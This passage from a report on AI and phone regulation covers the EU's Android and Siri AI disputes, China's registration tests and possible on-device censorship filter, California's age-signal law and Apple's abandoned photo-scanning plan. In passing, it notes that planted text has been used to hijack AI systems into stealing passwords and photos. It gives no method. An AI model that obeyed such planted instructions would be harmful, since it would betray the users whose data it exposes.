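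On the same day, the Commission ordered Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. Many of Google's strongest warnings are about that order. Google says the sharing would expose private searches without adequate anonymisation or consent, and its competition director, Oliver Bethell, told reporters that this could do "irreversible harm to user privacy". The Android order does not require Google to hand over anyone's search history, so those warnings are not evidence against it.

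Google announced on 29 September 2026 that it had appealed against both decisions. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google filed the cases at the EU General Court in Luxembourg. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*, Bethell said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", and Google maintained that Android was already open.

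An appeal does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders a suspension. Without such an order, Google has to publish its draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and meet the August deadline while the case continues. Rivals will probably be using the new features before the court rules. The General Court took until 2026 to decide Apple's 2023 challenge to the designation of iOS under the DMA.

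In early December 2026, Google still had to write the certification terms, and the draft was not due for almost two months. Competitors knew which categories Google could examine but did not yet have a final test to design for.

### Siri AI stays off European iPhones

On 8 June 2026, Apple introduced Siri AI and announced that it would not ship it on iPhones and iPads in the EU with iOS 27 and iPadOS 27. Apple Watches in the EU would not get it either, because they need a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. EU users would miss the new Siri app, writing tools, a Siri mode in the camera and other features. Developers in the EU would be unable to test their apps' Siri AI features on these devices. Macs and Apple's Vision Pro headset, whose operating systems the Commission has not designated, would still get Siri AI.

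Apple explained its decision in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026). By its account, the Commission's position is that launching Siri AI would oblige Apple to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access" to a user's device. Other assistants could read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app, without the user continuing to see and control what they did. Apple pointed out that researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

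The description leaves out a limit. The Commission says rivals must get equivalent access "subject to user consent", so Apple must let users grant that access but need not give every assistant the contents of every phone. The danger is still real, because users may consent carelessly.

Apple's argument also applies to Siri AI, because planted text can mislead it too. Apple can reasonably claim to know more about Siri's defences than about an unknown company's, but that is a reason to test rivals, as Google may do, and doesn't show that only Apple's assistant can be safe.

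The European Commission rejects Apple's account of the law. It says that nothing in the DMA prevents a gatekeeper from launching a product, and that Apple alone chose to withhold Siri AI. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said Apple was "simply unable to develop interoperability solutions" that met EU privacy and security standards, according to PYMNTS.

This is correct in a narrow sense, since Apple could have launched Siri AI and given rivals equivalent access on the same day. But if Apple was right that it could not yet do so safely, its only legal options were an unsafe launch or no launch. The Commission responds that Apple should have developed a safe way to give rivals access while it was developing Siri AI. Apple controls the design of both, and had known about Article 6(7) for years.

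### Trusted System Agent

Apple says it did design such a method, called Trusted System Agent. It describes this as an intermediary that would let other virtual assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI on devices in the EU. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months.

Little else is public. The name and description suggest system software that would sit between an assistant and the rest of the phone. If the assistant asked to read a message or place an order, the intermediary would pass on the request, change it or block it. This would resemble the mediator Pirch and colleagues recommend for AI agents, and would probably be safer than giving each assistant direct access to other apps.

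Apple's announcement left out details needed to judge whether the proposal would also be fair. Apple did not say whether Siri AI would have to go through the intermediary too, who would write the intermediary's rules, or whether the intermediary would ask the user about each action. It also did not say which features would arrive first or whether rivals and researchers could examine the software. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026), Apple said its proposal would protect privacy by limiting the data that assistants could access. Rivals would have little to complain about if Siri AI faced the same limits. Otherwise, they would not have the same access to data even if they were offered "the same features."

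Apple calls the 18 months a gradual rollout, while the Commission says Apple offered no concrete proposal that would comply and asked to be exempt from the law for 18 months or more. Both could be describing the same plan, in which Siri AI would have been available at the start and rivals would have received equivalent access in stages. For up to 18 months, Apple's assistant could have had abilities that others lacked. The Commission considers this illegal and says it might have entrenched Apple's position in a new market.

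Apple could fairly ask why Google has more time. Gemini stays on Android phones while Google prepares access for its competitors, which can take more than a year from the July decision, or two years for simultaneous wake words. The Commission could answer that Google's features were already in use when it set those deadlines, and that a specification decision does not excuse past breaches. But rivals on Android must still wait while Gemini gains users, which is the harm the Commission wanted to avoid on the iPhone.

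The July decision may allow Apple to make a better proposal. If Google can require certification for its most sensitive features, Apple could ask for a similar scheme on iOS, with published criteria and a four-week limit, and require Siri AI to pass the same tests. If the Commission refused, it would have to explain why it allowed screening on Android but not on iOS. Apple would have to let any rival that met the criteria use the features, even if Apple still distrusted the company behind it.

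On 13 May 2026, Apple (2026) objected to the Commission's draft measures for Google's Android, warning that voice-activated assistants could record audio accidentally and that giving them access to data and control over apps carried risks. Apple has the same duty as Google under Article 6(7), so a requirement imposed on Google could become the model for one imposed on Apple.

### Where the talks with Apple stand

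Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, discussed the matter by video on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that Siri AI remained blocked on EU iPhones.

Apple has continued to develop the assistant elsewhere. On 26 October it released iOS 27.2, which expanded Siri AI to new languages, MacRumors reported. This doesn't necessarily add new markets, since Siri AI can support Italian without being available on iPhones in Italy. Apple said in June that it had no timeline for the EU, and the Commission said it would continue discussing a solution. The talks appear not to have progressed further by early December 2026.

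The EU General Court (2026) ruled on the actions Apple brought in 2023. According to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*, the court dismissed Apple's challenge to the designation of iOS and the App Store. iOS therefore remains subject to Article 6(7). Apple has challenged the 2025 decision on connected devices in a separate case.

The stalemate affects other assistants too. Article 6(7) gives rivals a right to the features that Apple's own services use, so Apple would have to grant the access it objects to only once it launched Siri AI in the EU. While Apple withholds Siri AI there, an iPhone owner in Ghent can install a rival assistant but can't give it the abilities that Siri AI has on an iPhone in New York.

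## State approval of on-device AI in China

China's rules concern what an assistant may say, whichever company made it, while the European Union's order to Google concerns which companies' assistants can use a phone's features. A company must register a generative AI service, one that produces text, images or other content, with the government before offering it to the Chinese public. In July 2026 the government registered AI built into phones for the first time, including Apple's.

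### The legal basis

China built this system in stages. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's guide to the rules, begins its account in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms. Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people had to register them and assess their security. The same rules required companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations.

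China's rules specific to generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or divide the country. The measures also forbid pornography, ethnic hatred and harmful falsehoods and require companies to guard against discrimination, and users cannot turn any of these rules off.

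*Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual filing" requirement, under which a company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the CAC office in its province. More than 700 generative AI products had completed the process by December 2025, according to China Daily. The regulator also pursues products that break the rules. The first phase of a campaign this year dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

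### Test questions and refusal rates

A company has to pass a security assessment before filing. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set out the tests in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of core socialist values, nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial misconduct, other people's rights and unreliable answers.

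The company prepares three banks of questions, and testers draw from each.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |

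A model must refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything political and must give answers that the assessors accept.

The company writes the questions itself, within the government's categories, so it has to guess what officials would consider acceptable. The cap on refusals is the only part of the test that discourages excessive caution.

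The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard built on this document, took effect on 1 November 2025. Researchers at Georgetown University translated an earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), and wrote that it mainly aimed to prevent content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Their examples ranged from bullying and copyright infringement to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Many governments would want to prevent some of these, but a company can't register by complying with only the uncontroversial parts.

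The 2024 document assumed that providers could monitor their services in operation. Under it, providers were to suspend users who entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. When a model on a phone answers without an internet connection, no server can check the question or the reply, so any check has to be in the model or elsewhere on the phone.

### The July 2026 notice

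On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced that it had registered seven on-device services. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) lists the companies as Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia, and says the regulator had not previously cleared models made specifically for smartphones.

Apple had released Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for writing, photos and notifications, in the United States in October 2024. Its path to the Chinese list took more than 20 months:

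- In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed a partnership with Apple. Bloomberg reported that the features might arrive as early as May.
- In June 2025 trade disputes between the United States and China delayed the launch, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Expansion to China Progresses With New Feedback Form* (2025).
- In March 2026 some people in mainland China found that they could turn the features on. Apple called this a software glitch and said the launch depended on regulatory approval, City News Service reported. People who had already downloaded the model lost access to it.
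- In October 2026, after the CAC's approval, Apple received a second set of permits, this time from the industry ministry. These covered the addition of Alibaba's models to iPhones, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

The trade dispute accounts for part of Apple's wait for approval, so the length of the wait is a poor measure of how hard the content tests were. Meanwhile, Chinese phone makers could sell AI features, and several had already registered general-purpose models.

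Developers received the first official test version of Apple Intelligence for China on 4 November, as part of iOS 27.3, and Apple planned a public release in December. TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) lists its features, including Writing Tools, Live Translation, summaries of emails and notifications, and Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera sees. Siri AI is missing, as it is on iPhones in the EU, although some July coverage had interpreted the CAC's approval as including it.

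### What Alibaba and Baidu supply

An Alibaba spokesperson said in July that the company's Qwen family of AI models would be part of Apple Intelligence on Apple's phones, tablets, computers and headsets in China, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*. Apple confirmed the arrangement in an October announcement. TechNode reported that Qwen supports Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence in the test version.

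It is less clear how much of the system depends on Qwen. Hüber's *Qwen-Chatbot* compares the arrangement to Apple's use of ChatGPT elsewhere, where Siri can pass a question to an outside chatbot but Apple's own models do most of the work. The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China* supports this comparison, citing a Reuters report that Apple trained a separate model for China with Alibaba's help and became the first foreign company approved to offer its own model there. Samsung was on the same approval list, but Merits & Tree's digest notes that several Samsung flagship phones will carry MiniCPM, a Chinese company's model.

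The Interim Measures require registration but do not specify who must train the model. If Reuters is right, the common claim that Chinese law forces foreign companies to use a Chinese model is too simple, though Apple still ended up with two Chinese partners.

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, has confirmed only that it is developing features with Apple. TechNode (2026), citing unnamed sources, said in July that these included AI search and image understanding. In the November test version, Qwen supported Visual Intelligence, which Bloomberg had earlier attributed to Baidu. Early press reports are therefore an unreliable guide to which company will supply each feature in the finished product.

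### Evidence for a filter on the phone

Bloomberg reported that Alibaba was building an on-device system to analyse and modify the output of Apple's models, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (February 2025). The system would reportedly let the government direct the filtering without users knowing. Neither Apple nor Alibaba appears to have confirmed this publicly.

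Better evidence appeared in August 2026, in text found inside a test version of iOS 27. TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) reports that the text mentions a required security mechanism from an unnamed local company. The phone would download and update the mechanism automatically, and would process requests itself without sending them to Apple or the local company.

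This fits Bloomberg's report, because both describe a Chinese company's component working on the phone alongside Apple's model. But "security mechanism" could cover a filter for fraud and pornography as well as one for politics, and the text doesn't explain what happens to an answer the mechanism rejects. If Apple shows this text to users, they will at least know the component exists.

| Part of the Chinese version | Evidence | Standing |
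|---|---|---|
| Qwen in some features | Statements by Apple and Alibaba, and the November test version | Confirmed |
| Baidu's involvement | Baidu's statement | Confirmed, but its exact role rests on press reports |
| A model Apple trained for China | Reuters | Press report |
| A local company's security mechanism | Text in an iOS 27 test version | Strong evidence that it exists, little about what it does |
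| An Alibaba layer that alters Apple's output at the government's direction | Bloomberg | Press report |

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of how the Chinese version handles political questions. The nearest evidence is about chatbots. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models, including Baidu's, refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The study did not include Qwen. Apple's model could behave differently, but it had to meet the same standard.

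Questions are also the easiest part to test, because a refusal is visible. If a woman in Chengdu gets a long message from her cousin that mentions a protest outside a factory, and her phone's summary leaves out the protest, she may never notice. Nothing published shows that Apple's summaries do this, but a test made up only of questions would miss it.

### Why the operating system is a useful place for a censor

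These rules already apply when the teacher uses a chatbot, because every chatbot must register to operate legally in China. A model built into the operating system extends the rules to material that was never public, such as her notes, drafts and messages from relatives.

It can also spread to other apps. Since 2025 Apple has let developers use its on-device model in their apps (Apple, 2025). If it offers developers in China the same access, a diary app and a homework app could both use a model that has passed the government's tests, without their developers writing any filter. The teacher could delete either app, but the replacement might use the same model.

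After launch, Apple must still get government approval for updates to its AI models, according to the October report that ChinaTechNews.com carried. But the security mechanism would update automatically. If it works as a filter, a newly forbidden subject could disappear from answers within days, without a new model or any action by the phone's owner.

Apple could list every version of the security mechanism in a public log, as it does with the server software for Private Cloud Compute. Outsiders could then see when the filter changed and, if they had access to the file, might learn how. The Chinese government would probably object to a public record of what it wanted removed.

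On-device processing protects users in one respect. If requests never leave the phone, neither Apple nor its partner collects a list of the teacher's questions, whereas a chatbot company could have one to hand over. But the phone can still withhold an answer without sending her question to anyone.

### Place of sale and account region

Apple has restricted iPhone features for China before, based on either the phone's region setting or where it was sold. Phones set to the mainland China region don't show the Taiwanese flag emoji. In November 2022, Apple limited AirDrop, its wireless file-sharing feature, first on phones sold in mainland China.

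Before the Chinese launch, Apple's support page said Apple Intelligence would not work on iPhones bought in mainland China, or on iPhones bought elsewhere if the owner was in mainland China and had an Apple account registered there. In a post titled *Apple Intelligence* on Apple's developer forum, the owner of an iPhone with a mainland model number wrote that the features were missing even with the region set to the United States. The owner also remembered the phone having the features when it belonged to a relative, so the post is weak evidence about which rule was responsible.

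Bloomberg reported that the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence would run only on devices sold in China, and BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* says devices bought abroad will keep the original version. If so, two colleagues in a Shanghai office could ask their iPhones the same question and get answers from different models because one of them bought a phone in Singapore. A student who took a Shanghai phone to Toronto might still have the Chinese version there. Owners can't easily override a rule tied to the place of sale, and it can affect them in countries where the Chinese government has no authority.

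### The reasons Apple and the government give

The stated aims of the Interim Measures are to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest and people's legal rights. The government therefore presents registration as a consumer protection measure as well as a security one. Some of the tests do protect users, such as those for discrimination and unreliable medical information. The political tests protect the government from criticism, and users can't choose one set of tests without the other.

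Apple says, correctly, that it needs regulatory approval and is working to bring its AI features to China. This is consistent with what Tim Cook said in 2017, after Apple removed some privacy apps from its Chinese store: the company follows the law wherever it does business. But the approval requirement doesn't explain why Apple chose to offer the features in China, since it could legally have sold iPhones there without them.

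Competition is the usual explanation for Apple accepting the government's terms, though the commercial pressure was weaker than it had seemed. Apple was losing sales to Chinese brands with AI features when Bloomberg described the plan in early 2025. But in the second quarter of 2026, Apple's shipments in China rose 24.4% from a year earlier without Apple Intelligence, while the market shrank, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China*.

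### What people can still install

The many chatbots in China's iPhone App Store have to meet the same rules. In 2023 Apple removed many ChatGPT-like apps from the store and told developers they needed a Chinese permit. Unlike people in the EU, people in China can't install iPhone apps from competing stores, so Apple largely decides which chatbot apps they can use on an iPhone.

Computers are more open. Anyone can run an open-weight model on a Mac or PC, and AppleInsider reports that Alibaba has released versions of Qwen3 designed for Apple's hardware. The Interim Measures don't cover people who use AI without offering it to the public, so someone who runs a model at home for their own use doesn't have to register it. Other Chinese laws on online content still apply to what they publish.

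Chinese developers often train political limits into their open-weight models, but they can't stop others from modifying the models. In 2025 the US company Perplexity released a modified version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that answers questions the original avoided. The Chinese government can require a company to register a model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

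This weakens control over people who are willing to look for another model and have a computer that can run it. Most people will probably use whatever came with their phone, as the cook does when ordering dinner. Apple's Core AI tools also let developers build their own models into iPhone and Mac apps, but the iPhone apps still have to get into the Chinese App Store. Even then, such an app could only work with what the teacher gave it. It could proofread a lesson she pasted in, but iOS wouldn't let it replace the system's summaries of her messages.

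## Child-safety duties placed on operating systems

China's government decides what phone AI may say to users of all ages. Other governments have begun to give operating systems duties towards children. From January 2027, California will require operating systems to tell apps roughly how old a device's user is. Britain is preparing a law that would require phone software to detect nude images and block them unless the user has proved they are an adult. In 2021, Apple designed a different kind of on-device scanning to find images of child abuse, but withdrew it after an argument that still shapes the British and European debates.

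### What California's law requires

California passed the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) in 2025, and it applies from 1 January 2027. AB 1856 amended it in September 2026. The news organisation CalMatters publishes the amended text.

Under the Act, an operating system provider is anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" the system software on a computer, phone or other general-purpose device. Apple, Google and Microsoft clearly qualify. If the system has an account set-up feature, the provider must ask for the birth date or age of the device's main user. An adult must answer, and if the main user is a child, that adult must be the child's parent or guardian. Adults must give their own age too, because the 2026 amendments removed a definition that had limited "user" to children.

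The provider converts the answer into one of four age brackets and passes the bracket to apps. The California Legislature's analysis *AB 1043 (Wicks)* (2025) explains that the brackets match those in the state's consumer privacy law.

| Bracket | Why the age matters in California |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | A company needs a parent's permission to sell the child's data |
| 13 to 15 | The company needs the teenager's own permission |
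| 16 or 17 | The user is still a minor under other laws, including one on chatbots |
| 18 or over | The user is an adult |

Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a violation. The maximum penalty per affected child is $2,500 for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one. A developer that negligently ignored the signals of 2,000 children, once each, could owe $5 million, or $15 million if it did so intentionally. Companies that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable when a signal turns out to be wrong.

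### One signal, from set-up to a chatbot

Suppose a mother in Fresno buys a phone for her son, who is 14.

1. During set-up, the phone asks for the main user's age, and she enters his birth date.
2. The operating system works out that he is at least 13 and under 16.
3. He downloads an AI chatbot from the app store and opens it. The app has to request the signal.
4. The operating system or the store sends the bracket, without his name or birth date.
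5. The company behind the chatbot now has "actual knowledge" of his age range in the eyes of the law, even if it ignores the signal.
6. It must use the signal to comply with any law that protects users of that age.

The signal blocks nothing by itself. Like a TPM's record of start-up, its effect depends on what others do with it. Another 2025 California law, SB 243, imposes duties on operators of companion chatbots, which people use for continuing social conversation, when they know a user is a minor. They must tell the minor that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging the minor to take part in sexual conduct. Before the signal, a company could avoid these duties by not finding out how old its users were.

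Chatbots complicate this because users tell them so much about themselves. If the boy inherits his father's phone and nobody updates the age, the signal will indicate an adult, even though he may ask the chatbot for help with eighth-grade homework every evening. A developer must rely on its own information instead of the signal when that information is "clear and convincing". The Act's examples concern ages that an account holder has supplied, so it is uncertain whether a conversation would count. If it does, AI companies will have a legal reason to look through everyone's chats for signs that a user is underage.

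The Act also does not cover some ways of reaching an AI. Its definition of an application excludes components that nobody offers as a stand-alone app through a store, which may exclude an assistant built into the operating system. A provider must restrict its own applications at least as much as other companies', but that rule covers the assistant only if it counts as an application. The Act does not require a chatbot available only as a website to request the signal.

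The requirement is weaker for devices set up before 2027. The provider has until 1 July to offer a screen that "allows" the account holder to enter an age, whereas on a new device the account holder must enter one. Many families will probably never open the optional screen.

### The case for asking once

The usual alternative is to have each app or website check ages. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026) describes the problems with this. Asking users for a birth date doesn't prove their age. Checking identity documents is more reliable, but users may have to send them to dozens of platforms, and many teenagers have no suitable document. Estimating age from a face or from behaviour requires a lot of data and works worst near the age cutoffs.

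Collecting identity documents exposes users to data breaches. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a law firm's guide to the Act, cites the 2025 breach at Discord, a chat service, which exposed about 70,000 users' identity photos. If the boy in Fresno used 20 apps that each checked documents, 20 companies or their contractors might hold a copy of his passport. Under the Act, one company learns his birth date and the 20 apps receive only his age bracket.

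But the Act achieves this privacy by not verifying the stated age. It requires no identity document or face scan, so its accuracy depends on an honest answer to the same kind of question that the committee called worthless when apps ask it. Asking at set-up makes an honest answer more likely, since a parent is more likely to be present then than when a child downloads a game. The Act also forbids companies to prompt users to change their age, so an app can't encourage a child to try again with an earlier birth year.

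California lets parents, as account holders, choose what a phone reports about their child. This is like the owner override in the trusted computing dispute, which Schoen wanted so that owners could choose what their computers reported about their software. A mother who thinks her mature 15-year-old should use an adult service can say he is 18. This leaves the decision with families, but it also limits what legislators can expect of the age signal.

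Tsukayama (2026) argued for EFF in *A.B. 1043's Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone* that the law sacrifices free speech and privacy when lawmakers could address many of the harms in other ways. An age bracket reveals less than a passport, but it still lets every app's developer know that a child is using the app, including developers who would never have asked. A company that wants to avoid the cost of protecting minors can also turn them away. The film industry's trade body asked for a way to make operating systems block downloads by minors. The committee rejected this because any developer could then shut out children to avoid the law, and families would lose the choice.

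A growing number of laws depend on a user's age. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) lists new rules in New York and three Californian laws due to start on 1 January, including the Digital Age Assurance Act. With each such law, more of what a person can see depends on the same age signal.

### Linux and other volunteer systems

As first passed, the Act would have applied to anyone who developed an operating system. For Apple, adding a question to the set-up screen is a small job. Volunteers around the world develop Debian, a version of Linux, and it has no company that could build a signal for apps or defend a lawsuit. Its installer creates an account on the computer without contacting an outside service. Anyone may alter Debian and pass it on, so its developers couldn't guarantee that a copy still asked the question.

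Linux developers and EFF objected, and Buffy Wicks, the Assembly member who wrote the original law, proposed the amendments. According to CyberInsider (2026), the Senate passed them 39 to 0 and the Assembly 69 to 0. The exemption covers anyone who distributes an operating system under terms that let the recipient copy, redistribute and modify it, and does not name specific licences or systems.

Earlier drafts of the bill would also have extended the law by requiring browsers to request the signal and pass it to websites. Alajaji (2026), in *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*, reported the removal of that language in July. EFF then dropped its opposition to the bill (EFF, 2026).

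Debian and GrapheneOS now appear to be exempt. The status of commercial products that combine free and proprietary software is less certain. Valve's SteamOS, which runs on its handheld games computer, is based on Linux but comes with Valve's closed store. Tom's Hardware's *California moves to exempt Linux from its upcoming age verification law* suggests this could put Valve closer to Apple and Google than to Debian.

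The exemption also leaves a gap, because it changes the definition of an operating system provider but not that of an app store, which includes any public service that distributes apps from third-party developers. Read literally, that definition could cover F-Droid or the online archive from which Debian users install programs. Such a store must request a signal from the user's operating system provider, but Debian has no such provider under the law. A court would probably excuse a store that had nobody to ask, particularly as the Act takes technical limitations into account, but volunteers can't be sure.

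The Act may affect Linux users even though their systems are exempt. A chatbot company that receives no signal can treat the person as an adult, ask for an identity document or refuse service. If companies start to treat a missing signal as suspicious, which the Act does not forbid, exempt systems will face the exclusion that Schoen predicted for minority platforms and that GrapheneOS users encounter with banking apps.

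### Similar laws in other places

Other legislatures have asked for more certainty about users' ages. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Age Verification Bill Advances to Governor Newsom* (2025) describes California as following Texas and Utah, which passed App Store Accountability Acts earlier in 2025. The acts require app stores to verify age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Louisiana passed a similar law that year, and members of Congress introduced a federal version.

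A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, about a week before it was due to take effect, because it probably violated the First Amendment. He compared it to requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's permission for each child. Texas appealed. California's law is easier to defend on this point because a child there can download an app without anyone's consent.

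Brazil's law on children's digital safety, in force since March 2026, requires operating systems and app stores to determine users' ages by secure and auditable means and to give apps an age signal. The EU has instead funded a separate age-verification app, whose reliance on device attestation raised the difficulties described earlier.

Unlike these laws, which all concern facts about the phone's user, scanning examines what is on the phone. Apple made the most carefully designed attempt at scanning.

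### Apple's 2021 plan

Google, Microsoft and Facebook had long checked photos on their servers against lists of known child abuse images. Apple did much less, sending 265 reports in 2020 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, while Facebook sent more than 20 million. On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones themselves would check photos that their owners uploaded to iCloud Photos.

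The fingerprints in Secure Boot change completely if anyone alters a single bit, so they would fail to recognise an abuse image that someone had resized. Apple used a perceptual hash called NeuralHash, which gives the same fingerprint to copies of a picture that look alike. The plan worked as follows:

1. Child-protection organisations would supply fingerprints of known abuse images, and Apple would include them in iOS in a form that the owner couldn't read.
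2. Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute its fingerprint, compare it with the list and attach an encrypted voucher. Neither the owner nor the phone would learn whether the photo had matched.
3. Apple's servers could open the vouchers for matching photos only once an account had about 30 of them.
4. An Apple employee would look at small copies of those photos. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to the National Center.

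The third step relied on mathematics as well as a promise. Each matching voucher carried a piece of a key, and 30 pieces would reconstruct the key while 29 would reveal nothing about it. A straight line is a simpler example, because two points determine a line but infinitely many lines pass through one point. Apple's scheme hid the key in a curve that took about 30 points to determine.

Apple could fairly argue that this was more private than its rivals' checks, since a company that scans photos on its own servers can look at all of them. Apple would have learned nothing about the photos in an account with five accidental matches.

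### How often an innocent library would be flagged

In tests, Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with the National Center's list and found three false matches, about 1 in 33 million. In its calculations it assumed a much more pessimistic rate of 1 in a million, and it promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below 1 in a trillion per year.

The value of a threshold shows in a large library. Take 100,000 photos, none of them illegal, and Apple's pessimistic rate. The expected number of false matches is 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.1. If false matches are independent, the chance of at least one is

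*1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%*

Flagging people after a single match would therefore be intolerable. With an expected number of *m* matches, the chance of 30 or more is approximately

*m^30 × e^(−m) ÷ 30!*

With *m* = 0.1, the chance is about 3 × 10^(−63), which is effectively zero. It would reach 1 in a trillion only once the library held nearly 6 million photos.

The weak assumption is that accidental matches are independent of one another. People take ten pictures of the same birthday cake, and a perceptual hash is designed to treat similar pictures alike, so if one matches by accident, the other nine may too. Suppose the 100,000 photos come in 10,000 sets of ten, and each set has a 1 in a million chance of matching as a whole and otherwise doesn't match at all. Three accidental matches among the sets are then enough to produce 30 matching photos.

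| Rule, for 100,000 innocent photos | Chance of a wrong flag |
|---|---|
| One match, photos independent | 9.5% |
| 30 matches, photos independent | About 3 × 10^(−63) |
| 30 matches, photos in sets of ten that match together | About 1 in 6 million |

If a billion people had libraries like this, the third row would produce roughly 165 wrong flags. Apple also planned a second automatic comparison on its servers and then a human reviewer, who would see 30 harmless pictures. Accidental matches were therefore a manageable problem, even under these deliberately harsh assumptions.

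The calculation does not cover matches that someone causes deliberately. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers who had extracted NeuralHash from iOS published pairs of unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. To catch such matches, Apple would have depended on the second comparison and the reviewer.

### Who controls the list

Those figures measure only the chance that an innocent photo resembles something on the list by accident, not what the list contains. Suppose a government had 40 fingerprints added, one for each drawing in a banned series of political cartoons. Someone who had saved 30 of the drawings would exceed the threshold without any error by the system. Better matching would only make the system more effective at finding the cartoons.

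This was the main objection in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, October 2021), a paper by 14 security researchers on client-side scanning, meaning software that examines material on the user's own device. One of the researchers, Ross Anderson, had warned in 2002 that governments would use trusted computing to delete documents. Unlike a wiretap with a warrant, which reaches one suspect, client-side scanning reaches everyone who owns the device. Apple's system was limited to photos on their way to iCloud, but Apple could remove that limit in an update, and the same code could then check files that the owner had never shared. The paper credits Apple with a serious engineering effort by very capable people but concludes that the result was not trustworthy.

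Two Princeton researchers, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, had built a comparable system before Apple announced its own, and had reached a similar view. They wrote in the Washington Post that their system was dangerous because nothing in it limited the list to child-abuse material.

Apple replied to such criticism in August 2021 by describing several safeguards. The list would contain only fingerprints supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two countries. Every iPhone worldwide would carry the same list, and Apple would publish a fingerprint of the whole list so that people could check the copy on their phones. Human reviewers would notice if the matches were cartoons. Apple said it would refuse any government's demand to add other material.

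A published fingerprint is a strong safeguard in that it would prevent a government from secretly giving one dissident a special list. But it shows only that everyone has the same list, not what the list contains. With Private Cloud Compute, researchers can examine the software behind each entry in Apple's public log. Ordinary researchers could never examine the images behind the fingerprints on this list, because only a few authorised bodies may lawfully possess them. The other safeguards were policies that Apple could change or that a court could order it to change.

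The list problem may be partly solvable. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) describes protocols that would let several outside groups certify a list, let a company prove that a particular lawful image is not on it, and let users eventually learn of false matches. A dissident group could then demand proof that its cartoons were not on the list. Such proof would help only people who already knew which images to ask about, and the public would still have to trust the certifying groups. In 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, argued that safe on-device scanning was possible in many circumstances. The disagreement is largely about whether institutions like the certifying groups would withstand a government that wanted to misuse them.

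Apple paused the plan on 3 September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, saying that children could be protected without companies combing through personal data. When a campaign group called for scanning to be restored, an Apple executive replied in August 2023 with an argument the plan's critics had made, that searching for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

### Warnings that stay on the phone

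Apple kept one part of its 2021 announcement, Communication Safety, and released it that December. The feature uses an on-device model to recognise nudity in photos that a child sends or receives in Messages. It blurs the picture, warns the child and offers help. Apple had planned to notify parents when a child under 13 viewed or sent the picture anyway, but dropped this after critics pointed out that some children would be in danger from their parents. Apple later extended the feature to other parts of iOS, switched it on by default for children and offered adults an optional version.

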